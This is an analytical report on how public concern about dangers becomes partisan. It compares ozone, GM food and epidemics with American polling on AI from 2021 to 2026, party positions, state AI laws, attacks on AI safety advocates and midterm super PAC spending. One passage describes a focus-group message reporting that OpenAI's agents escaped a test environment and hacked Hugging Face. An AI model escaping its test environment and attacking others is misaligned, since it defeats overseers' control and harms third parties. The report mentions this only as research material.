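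Some Republicans did object. Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative. George H. W. Bush mocked Al Gore as "Ozone Man" in 1992, and two House Republicans introduced bills in 1995 to undo or delay the phase-out. None of this produced a popular movement of ozone sceptics like the one on climate change. That is weaker evidence that concern did not split by party than a poll by party would be. The remedy was also fairly cheap. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was developing substitutes and endorsed international limits in 1986.

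Concern about genetically modified (GM) food did not split Americans by party, although a partisan fight seemed likely because environmental groups opposed it, large companies sold it, and most scientists considered the approved crops safe. In polls from the mid-2010s, roughly four in ten Americans thought GM food was worse for their health than other food, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Politicians disagreed mostly within their parties. Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow helped write the labelling law that Congress passed in 2016, while Bernie Sanders, who sat with the Democrats, fought it as too weak.

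### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with climate change and COVID-19 in the United States. Many entries are rough judgements, especially those about who would bear the burden of the remedy.

| Case | Did leaders divide? | Was the remedy costly to one side's supporters? | Was it tied to an existing party dispute? | Who led the government? | Did concern split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
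| Climate change, US | Yes | Yes, in areas that produce fossil fuels | Yes, over regulation | Both parties in turn | Yes, Democrats more worried |
| COVID-19, US | Yes | Partly | Yes, over Trump | Republican, then Democrat | Yes, Democrats more worried |
| COVID-19, Canada, early 2020 | No | No clear difference | No | Liberal | Barely |
| COVID-19, Brazil | Yes | Unclear | Yes, over Bolsonaro | Bolsonaro, on the right | Yes, judging by behaviour |
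| HPV vaccine, from 2006 | Yes, but not neatly by party | Not in money, but it offended religious conservatives | Yes, over sex education | Republican at first | Yes, by cultural outlook |
| Hepatitis B vaccine, 1990s and 2000s | No | No | No | Both parties in turn | No sign of it |
| Hepatitis B vaccine, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, over COVID-19 vaccines | Republican | Yes, Democrats more favourable |
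| Ebola, 2014 | Yes, over the response | No | Yes, over Obama and borders | Democrat | Yes, Republicans more worried |
| Ozone, 1980s | Barely | A little | Partly, over regulation | Republican | No sign of it |
| GM food | Mostly within parties | Somewhat, for farmers | Barely | Both parties in turn | Barely |

Concern split by party in the six cases where leaders clearly divided and not in the other four. If the two were unrelated, two six-four splits would line up perfectly by chance once in 210 tries, assuming the ten cases were independent and classified impartially. But COVID-19 appears three times and hepatitis B twice, and it is easy to remember leaders as divided when you already know that the public was. Researchers also tend to write about cases that illustrate a theory well. Even a genuine match wouldn't show whether leaders caused the public to divide or whether they stayed united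 because their voters agreed.

Ties to an existing dispute match the splits almost as well as disagreement between party leaders does, so the table can't separate the two effects. Ozone comes closest to separating them. The parties already argued about regulation, and limits on CFCs were a form of it, but their leaders mostly agreed on the limits and no large split followed. Ozone is only one case, though, and the low cost of the remedy may also explain the result.

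The cost of the remedy predicts less reliably whether concern will split by party. Distancing was expensive in both Canada and the United States, but concern did not split by party in Canada. Americans did split over Ebola, although few of them would have lost anything from a travel ban. Cost may still influence leaders. Reagan might have refused to sign the Montreal Protocol if there had been no prospect of replacing CFCs.

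A few cases are better at disproving a general rule than at establishing one, because one clear exception can be enough.

### Whether conservatives are more or less fearful by temperament

Some psychologists have argued that conservatives are more sensitive to threats. In 2008, Douglas Oxley and colleagues studied 46 people in Nebraska and reported in *Science* that those who reacted more strongly to sudden noises and threatening pictures tended to favour policies such as higher defence spending. In 2020, Bert Bakker and colleagues found no such relationship in larger samples. COVID-19 gave rise to the opposite idea, that conservatives are less easily frightened.

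Neither version fits all the epidemics. Republicans were more worried about Ebola, while Democrats were more worried about COVID-19 and, in Bush's time, about bird flu (Los Angeles Times (2014)). A fixed difference in temperament can't explain why the parties switched places in the six years between Ebola and COVID-19. If conservatives particularly feared dangers from abroad, that would fit Ebola and the immigration story in the Zika experiment, but not bird flu or COVID-19, which also came from abroad.

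The president's party better explains which side worried more. Political scientists who have studied the pattern told the Los Angeles Times that people expect their own party to govern more competently, so they should worry less when it is in power. This explanation fits all three epidemics at first, but it doesn't fit COVID-19 after January 2021, when Democrats remained more worried under Biden. By then the parties had argued about the virus for a year, and people may have been reluctant to change their positions.

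Temperament or values could still have a modest effect. The difference between left-wing and right-wing Canadians existed even though their politicians agreed, and leaders may be able to amplify such a difference.

### Whether every prominent danger divides the parties

The gap between the parties over Ebola widened from 3 to 13 points in two weeks of heavy news coverage, which fits the idea that a danger splits the parties once enough people are talking about it. COVID-19 in Canada is a clear exception. By March 2020, it had displaced the environment and immigration in politicians' tweets, but supporters of different parties still agreed about how serious it was.

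Prominence may matter because it gives politicians a reason to take sides. Few politicians had much to gain from attacking the hepatitis B vaccine when most parents heard about it only from a doctor. Campaigners can also link a danger to an older dispute by accident. In an experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how group values affect views of risk, some people read a message that presented resistance to vaccines as part of general hostility to science. They began to divide over childhood vaccines along the same lines as over climate change.

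## Polls on AI: a party gap that changed direction

In 2021 Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats were, but by 2026 Democrats were more concerned. In six surveys, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

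| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13, Republicans more concerned |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 9, Republicans more concerned |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1, Democrats more concerned |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 7, Democrats more concerned |

The gap swung by 21 points in five years, nearly all of it after 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, so the gap hardly changed. Over the next three years, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans.

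In 2026 only 10% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats were more excited than concerned about AI. As the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell, the share who felt both equally rose from 31% to 40%. The question measures the balance between the two feelings, so some of these Republicans may be as concerned about AI as they were in 2023 but now see more benefits.

Pew's surveys are large, and the one in June 2025 had 5,023 participants (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). A 7-point gap in a sample of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1-point gap in 2025 could easily be.

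### Which voters changed their answers

Most of the change was among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. The share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while the share of conservative Republicans who were fell by 14 points. Views in the rest of each party did not change significantly. If about half of Democrats call themselves liberal, the 18-point rise among liberals accounts for about 9 points of the party's 10-point rise.

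Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans are also the furthest apart on climate change, but there moderate Democrats moved almost as far as liberal ones in the Yale and George Mason surveys. Moderates may or may not follow on AI. People with strong ideological views tend to follow politics closely, so they would be the first to hear a party cue. They also have firmer opinions about business and government, so they could have changed their minds about AI without one.

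The party gap on AI has moved faster than the gap on climate did. The gap on whether the effects of warming had begun grew by 30 points in the 11 years to 2008, or just under 3 points a year. The AI gap swung by 20 points in three years, or almost 7 points a year. But it is still only 7 points, compared with 54 for climate change in Gallup's 2026 poll.

Sorting could have produced this pattern, since the national total was the same (52%) in 2023 and 2026. But for party switching alone to cause a 20-point swing, about one in ten members of each party would have had to switch to the other within three years. Few people can have cared enough about AI to switch parties over it. Some may have switched for other reasons that correlate with their view of AI, so sorting could still explain a small part of the change.

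The party gap in predictions about jobs also reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said so, which means almost all the change was among Democrats. Allcott and colleagues paid people for accurate predictions of COVID-19 cases, but researchers can't do that for a forecast 20 years ahead, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is expressive responding rather than a change in belief.

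### A daily record of support for AI

Pew's surveys are too far apart to show when the party gap reversed. The sociologist Jones (2026) collected more frequent data for *Support for AI Development*. Since April 18, 2024, he has recruited 11 new American respondents every day and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By May 31, 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

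Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily samples to 0.46 in the last 30, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and was still higher when the data ended.

The crossover may have come a few months earlier or later than it appears. Jones has only about 330 respondents a month (eleven a day) to divide by party, so chance could put the wrong party ahead in any one month. The reversal itself is more certain, because it lasted for a year and a half.

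Jones's respondents are also volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only about 5% were 65 or older, and people who spend time on the site may know AI tools better than most Americans do. Each day's respondents are new, so the tracker can't show whether any individual changed their mind. It also measures support for AI development, not worry about AI. Someone can worry about AI and still want the United States to develop it, which may be why Pew found no clear party gap in concern as late as June 2025.

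### Wide and narrow gaps in 2026

In 2026 polls, the size of the party gap on AI depends heavily on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

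The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls the differences between the parties "negligible". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, shows wide gaps between the parties on some questions and narrow gaps on others.

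| Statement | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | about 75% | about 50% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41% | 36% |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% |
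| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% |
| AI models should go through a formal safety review before release | AI Policy Institute | 64% | 66% |

All these polls came before the midterm elections of November 2026, so they can't show whether the end of the campaign changed opinions.

Some of the variation may be real change over time. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults that found almost no party gap in how risky people thought AI was for society, with 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans choosing one of the top two answers. YouGov's figure 11 months later was only 4 points higher for Democrats but 18 points lower for Republicans. The two polls used different questions and samples, but if opinion did change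 between them, it changed more among Republicans.

### How wording changes the gap

The more a question invites people to judge the government or a politician, the wider the party gap tends to be. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), an earlier survey of 1,330 adults conducted in February and March 2026, found a 7-point gap on whether AI would have a negative impact on the country and a 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate it. In the same survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him on AI regulation.

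That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey. About a quarter of people said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, a larger share than on any other subject. Many Americans evidently didn't yet associate AI policy with either party.

Two of the AI Policy Institute's questions show how much a small change of wording can matter. When voters were asked whether they supported or opposed a formal review process, Republicans were 2 points more favourable than Democrats. When voters had to choose between a review like the one for new drugs and a lighter touch, 68% chose the review. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives the same total, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour, and these figures almost certainly come from the second question. Republican support was similar on both questions,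 but Democratic support was 12 points higher when the alternative was a lighter touch.

A gap on regulation may not be new either. A YouGov poll in September 2024, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 83% of Harris supporters and 66% of Trump supporters wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Republicans were still the more concerned party in Pew's survey that year. They seem to have been less supportive of AI regulation because they generally like regulation less, so the 22-point gap in Annenberg's summer survey is weak evidence about whether fear of AI has become partisan.

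Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support restrictions on AI when a question is about foreign threats. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats wanted to restrict exports of AI technology to hostile countries.

### Jobs, the environment and loss of control

The gap also depends on the kind of harm. In the summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on six areas of life over the next ten years. The table shows the shares who expected a negative impact.

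| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Education | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of news online | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |

The widest gap is on the environment, which the parties were already arguing about. Data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, use a lot of electricity and water. Among people who explained their answers to Jones, the odds of mentioning either one rose more than sixfold each year. If people come to see AI mainly as an environmental problem, opinion on it could divide along the same lines as opinion on climate change. However, a 2025 poll described in the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found a 13-point party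 gap on AI's environmental impact, which was narrower than the gap for any other industry in the poll.

In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to local data centres rose between spring and summer from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. This is unusually good evidence of people changing their minds, because 1,241 of the 1,320 summer participants had also answered in the spring. The party gap narrowed slightly, from 18 points to 15, even as the subject became more prominent in election campaigns.

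Few polls that report results by party include questions specifically about losing control of AI, and the ones above don't include a question about human extinction. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute's questions about an off switch and smarter-than-human AI cover the same subject. In a related University of Maryland survey, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

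These questions are easy to agree with. A voter who thinks AI will never escape human control can still want an off switch. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. And when more than 80% of both parties agree, any gap between them must be under 20 points. A better test would be to ask people how likely or how worrying they think a loss of control is, and to report the answers by party.

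The AI Policy Institute's sample is another reason for caution. It included only about 339 Republicans, so the true party gaps could easily be several points wider or narrower than the ones it found. The respondents were volunteers from online panels. Voters under 35 were also its least concerned age group, whereas Eom and colleagues, Annenberg and AP-NORC all found more concern among young adults than among older ones.

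The questions with the widest party gaps are vague in a different way, because someone who says AI is developing too fast might be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or rogue machines. The polls are therefore good evidence that Democrats now have a more negative view of AI overall than Republicans do, but there is hardly any evidence in them that Democrats are more afraid of losing control of it.

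### Party cues

If party cues caused the reversal, Republicans warmed to AI because Trump embraced it, and Democrats turned against it for the same reason. That would explain why the most ideological voters moved first, and why the gap kept growing between 2025 and 2026, when the president stayed the same but politicians took clearer positions (see the next section).

On some AI policies, though, Republican voters haven't followed the president. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Earlier that year, the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, ran three polls that found strong opposition in both parties to stopping states from regulating AI. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, only 20% of Republicans said they would bar states from regulating AI. Some Republicans may not have known Trump's position or may have disagreed with it.

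Voters also don't see AI as their party's issue. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters said their own party was better equipped to handle it, and roughly three in ten said neither was. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News poll in early March found that voters trusted neither party on AI.

Comparing each party with independents gives a rough idea of which party is unusual. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one. In YouGov's September poll, 45% of independents called the risks very serious, which was closer to the Democratic figure than the Republican one. Republicans' relative calm may therefore need a political explanation more than Democrats' concern does.

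### Trust in the president's party

Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. This fits his crossover date and Pew's figures, in which Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in all four surveys taken while Joe Biden was president. It also fits the epidemics described earlier, when people tended to worry less if their own party held the presidency.

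Trust in regulators follows a similar pattern. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Trust in the president can't fully explain the gap over the European Union, since its regulators don't answer to him. Democrats may also like its stricter approach to regulation.

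The timing only partly fits this explanation. Republican concern fell from 59% to 55% between 2023 and 2024, while Biden was still in office, though a drop that small could be partly chance. The gap then grew by another 6 points in Trump's second year. More importantly, Pew's series covers only one change of president, and much else happened in AI around the same time. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president, which the gap over COVID-19 did not do when Biden took office in 2021.

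### Dislike of particular companies

People may also judge AI by the companies that make it. In Axios's annual reputation survey with The Harris Poll, published in May 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Party gaps had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a gap of only 1 point.

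Anthropic had no such gap, though it should have if a general dislike of AI among Democrats caused the others. The company also stands out for its quarrel with Trump. The Washington Times reported that he and his defence secretary ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to let the government use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The companies' reputations may therefore depend partly on how close they seem to Trump, which would make an explanation based on reputation hard to separate from one based on party cues. But OpenAI and Anthropic differ in many other ways, and two companies aren't enough to establish a pattern.

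### Values and age

Some beliefs about AI may come from longstanding political values. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues sorted about 6,000 Americans and Canadians into four groups by who they thought would gain or lose from AI. The groups' beliefs matched existing political divisions. People who expected AI to replace workers wanted to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. Someone who already distrusts big business could reach the first view without a cue from any politician. But stable values can't explain why Republicans were more concerned in 2021 and Democrats in 2026, unless people's idea of AI changed in between.

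Age may explain part of the change. Axios points out that younger voters lean left and that many of them fear for entry-level jobs. Jones found that support for AI had fallen faster among younger people. If young Americans became more worried for reasons unrelated to party, concern would still rise more among Democrats. Comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age in each year would show how much of the reversal age does not explain.

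### Experiments with messages about AI

An experiment could help to separate these explanations by giving people the same warning about AI and varying only which party it came from. As of October 2026, there seem to be no published results from such an experiment. Mitts and Raviv (2024) described a similar one in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They randomly varied the content and source of a message about AI, then measured support for regulation, but their abstract doesn't include the results.

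The largest related experiment tested arguments without naming a real politician. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI. An optimistic version promised new jobs and support for the technology, a pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a third combined the two.

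Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who were initially positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, while those who were initially negative responded more to the optimistic one. Opinions therefore moved closer together, whereas a backlash would have moved them further apart.

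Battiston and colleagues think this may be why parties had given the issue so little attention, since parties look for subjects that divide voters. However, their statements left out the cue that matters most here, which is the party that holds the view. A Republican reading an anonymous warning about job losses has no reason to see it as a Democratic position. Like Tappin and colleagues' experiment, this one shows that arguments can persuade people on both sides, but it can't show what would happen once people associated each argument with a party.

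In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with about 2,100 people, participants were harder to talk out of a misconception when they believed the chatbot was biased against their party. This is evidence that people discount AI systems they associate with the other side, which is different from fearing AI.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberals and conservatives rated a message about AI as they listened to it. The first version of the message argued that AI could be catastrophic because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The liberals' reaction doesn't fit well with the idea that Democrats fear AI because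 they dislike the companies, although a warning about a product may seem especially believable when it comes from someone who sells it.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The new version was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. Conservatives may have distrusted the three men rather than what they said. But Engagious didn't assign people to the two versions at random, and it also changed other parts of the script. Focus groups are also small, and their members hear each other's opinions.

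One randomised study, Wang (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was still running in October 2026. It will test whether thinking about a group identity changes people's priorities on AI. Under the plan registered in August, 600 to 800 people say what they expect from AI, and some of them then reflect on either the economic group or the cultural group they belong to. Everyone then divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI, and says which policies they support. The study doesn't name a party, so it won't measure the effect of a party cue, and with so few participants it could miss a small or moderate difference between the two kinds of identity.

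## Parties, campaign money and AI risk since 2019

Party leaders split over what to do about climate change before they split over whether the danger was real. By late 2026 they had also split over what to do about AI, and President Trump had begun to dismiss some of the dangers. But several prominent Republicans wanted much stricter rules than he did, so Republican voters were getting conflicting cues from their own party.

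### State legislatures from 2019 to 2022

State legislatures were regulating AI years before it became a national issue. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They found that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties were close on some other questions and far apart on others.

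| Legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| call AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| think the risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| think the risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| think the risks of automating jobs outweigh the benefits | 30% | 18% |

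The widest gaps are on strict regulation, policing and weapons, which the parties were already arguing about. The narrow gaps are weak evidence of agreement, because only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, about 42 of them Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few people, a gap has to reach about 19 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The survey can therefore rule out a huge disagreement over AI's risks in general, but not a moderate one.

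Jacobson and colleagues also studied four of the five AI regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican legislator proposed a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some of the sponsor's colleagues denied that there was racial bias to fix, so the sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead. The Republican-dominated legislature then voted unanimously to open the software's workings to the public. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped write the bill.

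The parties in Illinois went from agreement to mild disagreement over AI in hiring. In 2019 both supported a law that required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against making some of these employers report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

Colorado legislators passed a bill on discrimination by insurers' AI in 2021 on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. The next year, some Republicans voted for a stricter measure that temporarily barred police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition software. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, opposed it.

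Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisanship from these cases: how sponsors define the problem, how strict the remedy is, who campaigns on each side, and which existing policy area the bill seems to belong to. AI touches so many policy areas that sponsors can often choose the least divisive one, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Idaho's sponsor did this by presenting his bill as a check on government technology rather than as criminal justice reform.

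They think agreement later narrowed because people began to link AI to issues already associated with one party or the other, and because lobbyists became better organised. Some of the early agreement may also have been shallow. A Republican could support a consent rule to prevent stricter regulation, while a Democrat supported it as a first step towards stricter regulation. The two would then disagree as soon as anyone proposed that regulation.

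Four cases can't show which trigger matters most, since Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses and remedy. The study also leaves out bills that failed, including any that failed because of party conflict. None of the four laws dealt with losing control of AI, so the study is better evidence of how parties come to disagree over regulation than of how a fear becomes partisan.

### The dispute in Washington

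In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had proposed removing the ban, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted with her once it was clear that he would lose. The Senate was just as united on climate treaties in 1997, months before the parties began to divide over the Kyoto Protocol.

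The White House kept trying to override state laws. House Republicans failed to add a similar ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill (Semafor's *State-level AI regulations*). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she wanted national rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order urging Congress to override state laws he considered too burdensome (Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*). The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk.

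By September 2026 the leaders of the two parties in the House were giving voters clear and opposite cues. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to but that a moratorium would give China the lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for Congress to act immediately to slow things down. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) also reported that Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, and Bernie Sanders had called for restrictions at the same event in Washington. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the deadlock in Congress to Trump's opposition to regulation.

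Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone further than most Democrats in trying to regulate AI. One of his bills would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about their most advanced models before release, and would let the department nationalise a model it considered too dangerous. This description comes from *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes the bill. Another of Hawley's bills would ban AI companions for minors, and has eight Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors. Reason also found that Republicans' federal bills tended to regulate the technology, while Democrats' bills tended to target people who misuse it. Some Republicans in Congress evidently did not share their party's usual dislike of regulation when it came to AI.

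Hawley and his usual partner, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, proposed state rules on AI in December 2025 and argued against letting Washington override them. Some of this dissent comes from people who think Trump is listening to the wrong advisers. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained that Trump's main adviser on AI represented Big Tech, not the president's own voters (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

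These disagreements give Republican voters more than one party cue to follow. A Republican who hears Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis as well as Trump can worry about AI without siding with Democrats. Republican voters' opposition to a ban on state AI laws, despite Trump's support for one, is consistent with this. But Republicans who wanted action on climate change also had leaders who agreed with them as late as 2008, and most of those leaders were gone or silent within a few years.

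Trump's quarrel with Anthropic could instead make concern about AI risk more partisan, because it gave his supporters a reason to see one of the companies that warn most about AI as an opponent. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) suggests the parties might agree to limit the use of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses behind the dispute. But in Jacobson and colleagues' survey, state legislators were already divided over the risks of such weapons.

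### Attacks on AI safety advocates in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. His posts received more than 170 million views. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to control its pace. Many people responded by attacking those who give such warnings.

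In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. One applied the label "doomer cult" to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded a lot of work on AI safety. Another linked AI safety to the "woke left". A third targeted METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine existed before Coxon's resignation but spiked after it.

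Many of the accounts belonged to people and organizations with a stake in the outcome, including the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups that oppose regulation, one of which Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund. Others belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype by AI companies. At about the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". He had used the same word in February 2020 for Democrats' criticism of his response to COVID-19, but this time he applied it to the danger itself.

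Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, so he also has a side in this dispute. His method can show who made the attacks, but it is weak evidence that anyone coordinated them. He searched for tweets attacking safety advocates and for accounts promoting those attacks, so he was bound to find plenty of both. Hostile posts would also have spiked if thousands of people had independently seen the same viral thread and disliked it. A count of posts supporting Coxon from equally prominent accounts would show whether the attacks were unusual or whether both sides were posting heavily.

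The critics say that the warnings are a paid campaign, meant to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic or to promote left-wing causes. None of them seems to have published a reply to Johnston's analysis. An opinion article on the website Dossier, written after the midterms, makes a more careful version of the case. It accuses Amodei of frightening people about a product he is racing to sell, just as his company prepares to offer shares to the public. It also asks why he keeps building if the danger is so grave, which is a reasonable question whatever someone's politics. A seller's warning about his own product may be especially believable, but critics suspect that regulation would hurt Anthropic's smaller competitors more than Anthropic.

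These attacks portray the people warning about AI as belonging to the side conservatives oppose, in an attempt to produce the dismissal described at the start. In the Zika experiment, a similar link to a disliked cause lowered some people's concern, but nobody has measured whether the September attacks had that effect. Conservatives in Engagious's summer focus groups were already unmoved by warnings from the heads of AI companies, so the attacks may have contributed little to later distrust of Amodei. Johnston also cites polling which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week that September than in the previous year. The warnings may have reached many more people than the replies did.

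### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 campaign. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First's parent group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published days after the vote, gives the two networks' results.

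| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Backed candidates elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many ran in safe seats and had little record on AI. A group that backs only likely winners can have a high success rate without influencing any result. Both networks' spending was small compared with the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the election.

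Some of the money is undisclosed. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors, and the side that wants tougher rules also has a transparency problem, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). It is therefore hard to say which side has more money in total, especially once research groups, charities and ordinary lobbying are included.

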